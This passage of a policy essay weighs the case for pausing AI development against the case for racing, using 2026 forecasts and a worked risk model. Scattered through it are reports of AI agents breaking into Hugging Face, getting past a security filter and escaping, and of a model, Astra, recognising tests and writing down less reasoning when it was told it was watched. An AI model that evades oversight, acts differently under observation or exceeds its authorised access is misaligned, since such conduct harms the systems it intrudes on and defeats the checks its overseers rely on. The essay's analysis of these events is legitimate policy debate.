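Narayanan and Kapoor could answer the second premise by saying that people adopt new tools slowly and so will have decades to adapt. That may be right about offices and hospitals, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for any business to adopt them, and OpenAI was not ready.

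One objection to the third premise is that AI could speed up the preparation too, for instance by doing alignment research. Perhaps it could, but the objection is weaker for legislation. The first of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems will apply more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed them.

The usual objection to the fourth premise is that people might waste a pause. Whether they would depends on who kept working during it and what they worked on.

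### The race case in four premises

1. Transformative AI may come soon.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage.
3. A worse rival may get there first.
4. Hurrying changes who wins.

Therefore one's own country or company should build it as fast as possible.

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for a race. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum condenses his argument: AI will be able to do any remote job by about 2027 and will be vastly superhuman about a year later, and its owner will then have a decisive military advantage because it will speed up every branch of science and technology. He expects the advantage to last. Dubach quotes an interview in which Aschenbrenner said that the world order for the next century and the survival of liberal democracy were at stake.

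The history of the atomic bomb is a reason to doubt the second premise. The United States tested one in 1945 and the Soviet Union did so four years later, so being first did not bring lasting control. Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that AI, unlike a bomb, could improve itself, which might turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. This reply depends on a second forecast, about how fast AI would improve itself after reaching human level. Someone could accept his date for AGI and still doubt that superintelligence would follow within a year.

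Which rival is worse depends on who is speaking, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States. As for whether the rival may be first, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in August 2026 that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of very fast progress by the group's members, had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign that this had happened. Still, seven months is not long, and theft could close the gap in a day. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that American labs were handing the Chinese Communist Party their key secrets "on a silver platter".

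Theft also weakens the premise that hurrying changes who wins. If a rival can steal a finished model, a country that hurries is paying for both sides' research and would do better to spend its first billions on security. Aschenbrenner's position is consistent because he also wants the labs secured, but a politician who repeats only his call for speed leaves the problem of theft unanswered.

The belief in a race between AI companies was partly self-fulfilling, and the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar objection about countries. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to eliminate several existential threats in the twentieth century because they treated them as matters of national defence instead of dangers to everyone. If America and China both hurry, perhaps neither will gain ground on the other. But China may be hurrying anyway. Members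 of the AI Futures Project suspect that interest in AGI has grown there, as it has elsewhere, but say they are not experts on China.

### Importance and urgency

Writing a will is important for anyone with young children, but it is urgent only for someone who may die soon. A healthy thirty-year-old parent who puts it off for a year will probably lose nothing. But if she does die that year, the fact that her death was unlikely won't help her children.

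Importance here means how much good an action does if people take it in time, and urgency means how much is lost by waiting a year. Nearness mainly affects urgency, and a worked example with entirely invented inputs can show how strongly.

Suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived already, and that half the probability of arrival falls within the next M years. The chance that it arrives within t years is then

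1 − 2^(−t/M).

Over one year this is 15.9 per cent if M is 4 and 2.8 per cent if M is 24. Over ten years it is 82 per cent and 25 per cent respectively, so only someone who believes the 82 per cent figure accepts the nearness assumption.

Suppose that AI arriving today would carry a 20 per cent chance of disaster, that this risk would fall evenly to zero over eight years of preparation, and that people prepare only during a pause. A two-year pause would then reduce the risk by 5 percentage points. If governments delay the pause by a year, they lose that reduction only if AI arrives during that year, so the expected loss is 5 points multiplied by the chance that it does.

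In a simple example of the race, two countries are level. With great effort, one could pull a year ahead, but its rival would catch up by the end of the year. The lead helps only if AI arrives while it lasts, in which case it is certain to prevent a victory by the worse rival. In this example, such a victory would be as bad as an extra 10 points of danger.

| | M = 4 | M = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI arrives within a year | 15.9% | 2.8% |
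| Loss from putting off the pause for a year | 0.80 points | 0.14 points |
| Gain from a one-year lead | 1.59 points | 0.28 points |

Raising M from 4 to 24 divides both the loss and the gain by about 5.6. Evidence that AI is near is therefore a reason to take both arguments more seriously, but not to prefer either one. The race is worth twice as much as the pause in both columns only because the invented 10 points are twice the invented 5. If a rival's victory were instead as bad as 2.5 points of danger, the pause would be worth twice as much in both columns. Anyone who concludes "so we must win" or "so we must stop" directly from "AI is coming soon" relies on an unstated premise.

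If AI poses no danger, delaying a pause does no harm, however soon AI arrives, but a lead over rivals keeps its full value. An accelerationist who thinks AI is safe and fears China sees the choice roughly this way. If instead the first to build AI gains no lasting advantage, the lead is worthless, but the case for a pause is unchanged. MIRI's staff are close to this position, since they think a superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else.

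The example is too simple, partly because it leaves out the preparation people are already doing. If they kept reducing the danger at the same rate without a pause, the loss from a year's delay would stay the same, but the pause would be worth less. It would remove about 3.5 points if M is 4 but only about 0.9 if M is 24, because in the second case the danger would often have gone by the time AI arrived. So nearness can affect how important a pause is as well as how urgent it is.

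The example also treats the pause and the race separately, though each can undermine the aim of the other. A country that pauses alone may lose its lead, and one that hurries may make AI arrive sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare.

### Whether anyone would prepare during a pause

The 5-point benefit in the example depends on a two-year pause producing two years of useful preparation. If people did only half that much preparation, the benefit would halve. It might disappear if the pause made them complacent.

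The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2023 that its proposed pause applied to a very small pool of developers. Legislators, university researchers and the companies' own safety teams could have continued their work during the pause, and they would still have had GPT-4 to study.

An earlier pause, in biology, went well. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February they met at Asilomar in California, after which the AI principles were later named, and replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines. But few laboratories could do such experiments then, and no company had billions of dollars of revenue that depended on them.

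The evidence from AI companies is more limited. The two-week pause that OpenAI announced in August 2026 did not stop another of its agents from getting past a security filter in September, but that doesn't show that a two-year pause would achieve nothing.

A more serious doubt is whether people can prepare for systems that do not exist yet. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that safety research makes moderate progress until developers have a system capable of AGI. They can then test the real system and use it to help with the research, so progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for perhaps another year. After that he expects the easier problems to run out. On these assumptions the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

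Amodei rejected the 2023 pause for a similar reason, that the models were too weak to teach researchers much. If both men are right, nearness strengthens the case for a pause in two ways, by raising the chance that AI arrives while people wait and by making a pause now late enough to be useful. Suppose an early pause achieved only a quarter as much as the one in the example. If M is 4, putting it off for a year would then lose 0.2 points instead of 0.8.

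Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended, before people had adapted to the intermediate systems. If governments exempted military work, the pause would push AI development into the least transparent branch of the state.

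However, a plan to pause at the last moment works only if someone can tell when the last moment is. Bostrom himself observes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a company that stopped alone would soon lose its lead. A pause agreed between governments could last longer, but they would have to negotiate it before they needed it.

Delay also has a downside even if AI is safe in the end. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and supposes that superintelligence would cure diseases and ageing. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40. Building it at once would then lengthen the average life even if the chance that it kills everyone were as high as 97 per cent, because the remaining 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

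When waiting makes AI safer, the delay that maximises expected years of life in his simplest model is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the danger today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the danger is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it halves every year, the best delay is about two and a half years.

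These results depend heavily on the 1,400 years, the kind of promise that critics call hype. They also count only people alive now, not the generations that extinction would prevent. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent. When commenters on LessWrong criticised *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not claim its moral standpoint was correct, only that it might form part of a more plausible view.

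*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) leaves aside immortality and weighs the danger of launching AI against the other catastrophes that might happen while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that it would be rational for selfish people, who mainly want to survive themselves, to accept even larger risks. Neither model shows that a pause is a mistake, but anyone who proposes a long one has to account for what happens during it.

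### When forecasters expect it

In 2026 forecasters disagreed by decades, partly because they were forecasting different things. In spring the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Its demanding definition required AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

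The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower milestones. One is an automated coder, good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Another, from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is a superhuman AI researcher, good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

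Company leaders also predict dates. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports dates from Demis Hassabis, and Inc. Russia reports a forecast by Shane Legg, his co-founder at Google DeepMind. The website Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone on two levels of general AI.

| Who, and when in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
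| Its superforecasters, April–May | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus, July | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Hassabis, October | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
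| Legg, November | AGI | 65% by 2028 |

Some forecasts don't define what they predict. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of its predictions for the coming year is "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Lee asks how he will grade "AGI 2027".

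None of the milestones in the table is quite transformative AI. The closest question came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked the same panel where AI would rank by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological impact. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that its impact would be at least comparable to agriculture's. If the chance is the same every year, that gives an M of about 22, close to the far column of the worked example.

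But experts don't expect a constant rate. They give AGI only a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100. On their view, the chance of AGI arriving next year is lower than the example's 2.8 per cent. Someone who agreed with Lifland and colleagues, and counted a superhuman AI researcher as transformative AI, would put the chance of transformative AI arriving next year above 50 per cent. The loss from putting off the pause in the example would then be over 2.5 points, about eighteen times the loss if M were 24.

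The experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median is therefore a poor summary of their views.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This is the right assumption for the pause case, because anyone deciding whether to pause needs to know what would happen without a pause. But it produces earlier dates than a forecast that allowed for new laws or companies' own delays.

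### How earlier forecasts fared

Several well-informed groups have recently underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a forecasting tournament. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

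The 2026 panel did no better on a short-term question. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of the year, the best AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

Mathematics may have produced a larger surprise. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, prepared with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that a week later Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of independent technical checks, and that the proof passed the main ones. The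 Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognised the problem as solved. If it does, the solution will have come the year after the forecast, which few of the experts can have expected, though that will not show that 60 per cent was a bad estimate.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his conclusion suits him, but he also says his own forecasts were too slow.

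This counts against the assumption that company leaders exaggerate and independent forecasters do not. But it doesn't make the leaders reliable about AGI, because most of the forecasts that can be graded so far concern tests and products. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and by October he was saying two to three. According to Tom's Guide, he acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. His motive may be good, but listeners can no longer be sure how much of his urgency reflects what he expects to happen.

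The AI Futures Project has a mixed forecasting record, which it reviews publicly. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the dates in the AI 2027 scenario were close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the group began writing. In August 2026 the group estimated that events had moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. The scenario was wrong about China but, by its authors' own assessment, very accurate about coding in early 2026.

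Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by 10 November he thought one would probably arrive in 2027. He made the last change mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

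Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. On OpenAI's own work, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. His objection is good because benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks that a computer can mark. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, whose acceleration changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. He says Anthropic has not published enough detail.

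A reader who thinks these forecasts equally likely should average the chances of arrival they imply, not the dates. In the worked example, averaging the chances for M values of 4 and 24 gives a 9.4 per cent chance of arrival within a year and a loss of 0.47 points from delaying a pause by a year. Averaging the dates gives an M of 14, a 4.8 per cent chance and a loss of 0.24 points. The value of a one-year lead is also almost twice as high when the chances are averaged. Being unsure when AI will arrive is therefore a weaker reason to wait than it seems, both for someone who wants to pause and for someone who wants to race.

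## Whether either case survives if transformative AI is decades away

Suppose transformative AI will not arrive before 2055, a little later than the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects. In the worked example, a wait that long removes most of the urgency of both a pause and a race. But many people who want restraint, and many who want speed, have reasons that don't involve transformative AI, and a distant date doesn't weaken those reasons.

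### Restraint because of present harms

In May 2019 San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition. The city's supervisors could vote for the ban without having a view on superintelligence. The software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people, and opponents would have objected to constant surveillance even if the software had made no mistakes.

Reasons of this kind support limits on what people do with AI, whereas the pause case is for limits on building stronger models. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT exactly as they do today. She means this as reassurance, but it also implies that a frontier pause would do little for someone whose classmates make deepfakes of her, because they would still have the program.

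The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, combines the two kinds of restraint. It would halt construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the halt, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. More than 100 communities had already imposed moratoriums, but PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* described the federal bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

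Ocasio-Cortez argued mainly from harms that had already happened, such as surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. Sanders also warned of doom. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), listed "the future of humanity" among the things that new safeguards must protect. In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office, replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability" and kept almost everything else. So the bill's sponsors could evidently argue for it without mentioning extinction.

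The remaining reasons for the bill are only loosely related to what it would do. If data centres raise household electricity bills, a state could make their owners pay for the new power lines, which is a much smaller step than a national halt. Stopping construction also wouldn't remove any deepfakes. The halt makes more sense as a way to pressure the companies, which would have to support some kind of AI law before they could build again.

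Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, complains that Sanders has accepted the industry's story of imminent transformation. Sanders had warned that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years, a figure his staff got by asking ChatGPT to analyse federal job descriptions. Scherer gives a reason for restraint that is stronger if AI develops slowly. Big technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, much of it borrowed, and many of the loans for data centres fall due within a few years. If the revenue comes later than lenders expect, a crash could follow even if AI eventually transforms the economy. Some of Scherer's evidence that AI is useless is out of date, including a study of early 2025 tools in which AI slowed programmers by 19 per cent, but his worry about debt depends on when the revenue arrives and doesn't require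 AI to be useless.

### Slow institutions and Collingridge's dilemma

Governments are slow, which is another reason to start early. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't open for signature until 1968, 23 years later. If an agreement on AI took as long, governments would have to start work by 2032 to have it ready by 2055.

*Radical Optionality*, a paper on the Institute for Law & AI's website, makes a similar point. It starts from a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years and argues that society can't wait until it arrives to prepare, because the institutions needed to govern it will take years to build. If the date is 2055, most of the urgency disappears. A government that needed fifteen years to prepare would still have to start by 2040, and earlier if it wasn't sure of the date. But this is a reason to hire experts and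 write laws, which a government can do while research continues.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, gave a more general reason for acting early in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His argument, called Collingridge's dilemma, is that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many jobs, businesses and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

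The algorithms that choose what people see on social media fit his description. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that researchers still dispute which social ills these algorithms cause. Legislators could have changed the algorithms easily when few people used them, but they would hardly have known what changes to require.

People learn what a technology does largely by using it, so the early pause that the dilemma may seem to favour would also prolong their ignorance. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out badly. For AI, this might mean preventing a country's hospitals from all depending on one company's model. It would also be a reason for caution about data centres, which are hard to move once built.

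A long early pause would also use up political support. If governments halted frontier research now because of a danger in 2055, they would have to defend the halt for almost thirty years to voters who saw its drawbacks every year but none of its benefits. Bostrom's worry that people would refuse to pause a second time is much more serious over a period that long. A ban on facial recognition doesn't have this problem, because the people it protects benefit immediately.

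People might also prepare for the wrong system. In the 2010s MIRI's researchers put much of their effort into the mathematics of idealised reasoners, but companies then built language models by training them on text. Forecasts of society may be even less reliable than forecasts of technology. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, described what he expected AI to be like by 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society mostly pointed the wrong way, a point he conceded. Detailed plans for 2055 are therefore unlikely to be much use, but secure software and officials who understand computers would be useful whatever system arrived.

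### Ordinary reasons to hurry

According to the race case, whoever builds transformative AI first gains a lasting advantage. If nobody will build it for decades, companies will still compete for customers and countries for trade, but a country that falls behind one year can catch up the next.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that in past industrial revolutions countries gained more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than from inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy, in Ding's account, because it spread machine tools through many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them. Japan's lead in electronics in the 1980s did not let it overtake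 the United States, which put computers to wider use. Ding thinks people who judge China by its breakthroughs overestimate it, because it is worse at spreading inventions than at making them.

Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity to show how long a technology takes to spread. Factory owners gained little by electrifying their existing factories. The large gains came almost forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines. A country that followed Ding's advice would hurry to train workers, digitise records and clarify who is liable when AI makes a mistake. It might not need to train the largest model itself if it could buy access to one.

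Even this hurry has limits. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and gave doctors too many false alarms. In driverless cars, the cautious Waymo overtook Cruise, which took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its driverless unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think caution helped Waymo succeed. They may be right, but they compare only four companies, and Waymo also had Google's money.

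Military use is more urgent. Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* reports Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that a group tied to Iran used Claude to pick which American warships to strike. A navy facing such an enemy can't wait until 2055, and if war breaks out, being a few months behind may lead to deaths. So it has good reason to quickly test current systems, defend against them and field those that work. But armed forces have to treat any new weapon this way, and the urgency doesn't mean that one side will win permanently. The group was also using an American company's product. A more powerful American model wouldn't have stopped it, though better control over who used the existing one might have.

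### Marcus and Newport

Gary Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter although he didn't think AGI was close. In an essay that month, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he explained that his immediate worry was mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that companies release to millions of people anyway. Criminals could use them for fraud and propaganda. In February he and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, had suggested that governments let research continue but hold back the wide release of risky systems.

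The February proposal suited his reasons better than the letter did, because the letter called for a pause on models stronger than GPT-4, which would have left GPT-4 in use. The pause would still have kept the next unreliable system off the market for a while and given legislators time to catch up. He could later blame doomers for speeding up AI without contradicting himself, because his reasons for signing didn't depend on a belief in AGI.

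Cal Newport is more dismissive of superintelligence and wants stronger action. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and he considers recursive self-improvement a story Silicon Valley has told since the 1960s. But he thinks people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about what they damage on the way, and he blames this belief for the attack on Hugging Face. Like Seymour, he stresses that OpenAI had loosened its agents' restrictions. He compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a motorway, hoping one will finish the course before it crashes.

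Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies continue this way, and he wants somebody to intervene but doesn't say how. He denies that this would hand AI to China. He argues that many of AI's greatest successes, such as systems that study proteins, have little to do with language models, so restraining OpenAI and Anthropic would leave most AI research alone.

One reader objected that agents from Meta and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped, so the trouble can't come only from the odd beliefs of two companies. Newport could answer that Meta is pursuing superintelligence too, and has a laboratory named after it, but ordinary competition could make a company just as careless. The same reader noted that the best models scored below 2 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 early in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's like-for-like score for the best model later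 reached 62.7 per cent, which is short of the reader's claim that models had "completely solved" the test by September. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with Newport's confidence that superintelligence is "many, many" innovations away. His complaint about negligence doesn't depend on that confidence, because a company that lets its agents break into another company has been careless whether superintelligence is near, distant or impossible.

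The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) takes a similar view without mocking anyone. The columnist argues that people can support a slowdown without fearing extinction, because rogue agents might take over large parts of the internet, and that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear plants for the damage they could do. The urgency of a pause on these grounds depends on when agents could take over that much of the internet, which Amodei put at 6 to 12 months away and which might be decades before AI transforms the economy.

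### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor want neither a pause nor a race. In their April 2025 essay, they separate four stages that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and their use spreads as organisations and laws change. Researchers can invent methods very quickly without making that spread any faster.

They found that most of about fifty applications that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, used decades-old statistical techniques. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Business adoption has probably sped up since then, judging by Anthropic's revenue, but so much of that revenue came from a few large customers that it is weak evidence that AI has spread widely. Mint's *Data-centre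 slowdown* observes that AI can now solve famous mathematical problems, while the columnist's bank still lacks a chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer.

Some of the delay comes from having to learn in the real world. AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

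Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI does good or harm mostly when people deploy it, so society can protect itself at that stage. For example, a scammer might use AI to write an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can catch the message, and the browser can block the fake website. Such defenses are part of what they call resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Resilience also includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, protecting whistleblowers and helping hospitals find security flaws in their software. Most of this would be worth doing whether transformative AI came in 2030 or 2060.

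Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue against nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on freely available models. As in their reply to the pause letter, they say that the knowledge has already spread too far, so governments would have to impose ever harsher limits. The limits would also make society depend on a few companies, and one flaw could then affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through machines that all ran Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their own proposals, such as releasing more models openly, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever existed.

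On racing, they think a country that adopts AI carelessly will mostly hurt itself. Nuclear power never set off an arms race the way nuclear weapons did, because the country that builds an unsafe reactor suffers most of the damage. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because Aschenbrenner's case for a race is mainly military.

They later clarified in the 2025 guide that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them, because they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep growing fast. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not of danger. They said the two arguments are separate, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. They also accepted that nonproliferation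 might gain a few months, which they want governments to use to build resilience.

Narayanan and his co-author on *AI as Normal Technology* had also become less optimistic about governments. In a 2025 talk at the World Bank, Narayanan said of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". By May 2026 the two called governments' efforts at resilience underwhelming, and could point to no concrete federal action in the United States, even on transparency rules that both camps support. Acting alone, a president can pressure a few AI companies, but resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and schools to cooperate. The slowness of these same institutions makes a pause attractive to other people.

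### Replies from the events of 2026

Narayanan's main forecast in 2026 was still that AI will transform the economy over decades, according to Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. Mounk sympathises, having heard someone in Silicon Valley predict in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a green field in eighteen months. But he thinks a technology on the scale of electricity is hardly normal. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Both critics disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mostly about what counts as normal.

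The Hugging Face attack is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025 they argued that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gave it access to important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". But nobody gave OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't shut them down until Hugging Face had raised the alarm. OpenAI then paused some of its training, which is the kind of correction Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but it came too late to prevent the harm. They could reply that better security at both companies would have stopped the agents, which is an argument for resilience. Even so, the attack shows that AI can do harm before anyone deploys it.

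The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) also describes a change of mind caused by the events of that summer. The writer worried about AI early on, then grew sceptical because he found GPT-4 a bad writer and thinker. He now cites solutions to great mathematical problems, at least 20 felonies by rogue AIs, and companies that train models to reason in ways people can't read. He wants voters to take power from the companies immediately. None of his evidence shows that the economy will change quickly, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of it and keep their forecast. But the evidence counts against their view that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

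They also made some testable predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In September 2026 the Hindustan Times reported in a headline that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters. If so, this prediction looks doubtful, though beating some individuals is easier than beating a trained team.

Recursive self-improvement may matter most. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, treats it as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a self-improving AI would still meet obstacles outside the computer, such as slow experiments and cautious customers, but they say in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Since then, METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress has suggested that AI is already speeding up its own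 development. But one of the follow-up essays that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* reports that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In the two case studies behind that essay, by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

### If transformative AI is near

If instead Lifland and colleagues are right and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, neither a pause nor a race follows from that alone.

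In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes three things that make AI development safer: progress in safety research, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. If the first two were good enough, people might not need the third even if transformative AI arrived next year. Rodriguez gives evidence that they aren't. Testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could recognise about half of their tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether it was safe. This is a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on any forecast.

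A pause also has to achieve something. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, an Indian government policy institute, supports a planned pause but says in The Tribune's *OpenAI agents not proof AI is 'out of control', need stronger guardrails* that it would be "a delay with no plan" without equal investment in safety. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that rivals catch up within months, which is a good objection to a pause by one country but a weaker one to a pause that the rivals join.

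The case for racing depends on a lasting lead. The Mint columnist doubts that the first company with a self-improving model would stay ahead for more than a month or two, since rivals hire each other's staff and have repeatedly overtaken one another. A short lead might be enough if the leader used it to disable its competitors, but anyone who wants a race for that reason should say so. The columnist also suspects that each company's leader trusts only himself with such power. They can't all be right, and no one can use a forecast to decide which of them to trust.

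Some companies would hurry even if transformative AI were decades away. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar requirements. A company that expected AGI in 2055 could adopt the same rule just because it feared losing customers.
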